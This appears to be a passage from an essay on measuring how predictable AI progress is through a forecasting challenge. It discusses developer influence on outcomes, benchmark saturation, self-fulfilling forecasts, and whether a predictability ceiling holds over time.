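AI developers can read the teams' predictions and act on them, unlike the families in the Fragile Families study. They also decide which skills to train, when to release a model and which scores to publish. Independent tests, fixed dates and unpublished benchmarks would make it harder for developers to aim for a particular result, but they can't stop a company from delaying a release. Such decisions are a real source of uncertainty for outsiders, so a measure of predictability ought to include them. The tier with planned methods could also include planned release dates, which would help show how much of the uncertainty comes from release timing. Developers' employees who take part should not receive money for accuracy, since some could change the outcome.

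Benchmarks also saturate, which can make progress look more predictable than it is. At a starting score of 90%, the trend in the earlier example would predict 95%, and a jump would begin at about 98%. If 5% of the questions are faulty, no model can legitimately score 98%, so "no jump" becomes an easy forecast. Limiting the challenge to benchmarks with scores below 70% only postpones the problem, because scores can rise most of the way to the top in one year, as happened with FrontierMath. The organisers could add harder questions halfway through, but only under a rule they had published beforehand.

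A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere gives the example of a forecast of high risk that leads people to reduce the risk, which makes the forecast look wrong. A prediction of rapid progress could also help make itself true by attracting investment. Sealing every forecast until the end of the round would prevent this feedback, but it would make the forecasts useless to anyone who has to plan for that year. This feedback matters less for a benchmark score than for a catastrophe, because few people would change their plans over ten points on a programming test. But the challenge would be least suited to the forecasts that matter most to governments, because those are the most likely to affect behaviour.

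The hardest objection to answer is that a ceiling measured in one period may not hold in the next. Sempere points out that people who always predict no change can do well for a long time. If a disaster has a 2% chance each year, someone who says 0% will have a slightly better record than someone who says 2% until it happens. If a training method with a large effect arrives in one year out of four, there is a 42% chance that three rounds in a row will miss it. If they did, extending the trend would look like an excellent method, and AI progress would seem easy to predict.

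Running more rounds helps with this, but it conflicts with the need for a large sample. Nine years of results amount to 100 independent cases only if the ceiling stays roughly the same, and models in the ninth year may have little in common with those in the first. The organisers could report each year separately and combine only the years that look alike. With 11 independent cases a year, however, they would usually fail to detect even a fall in the true squared correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 between two rounds, so most years would look alike.
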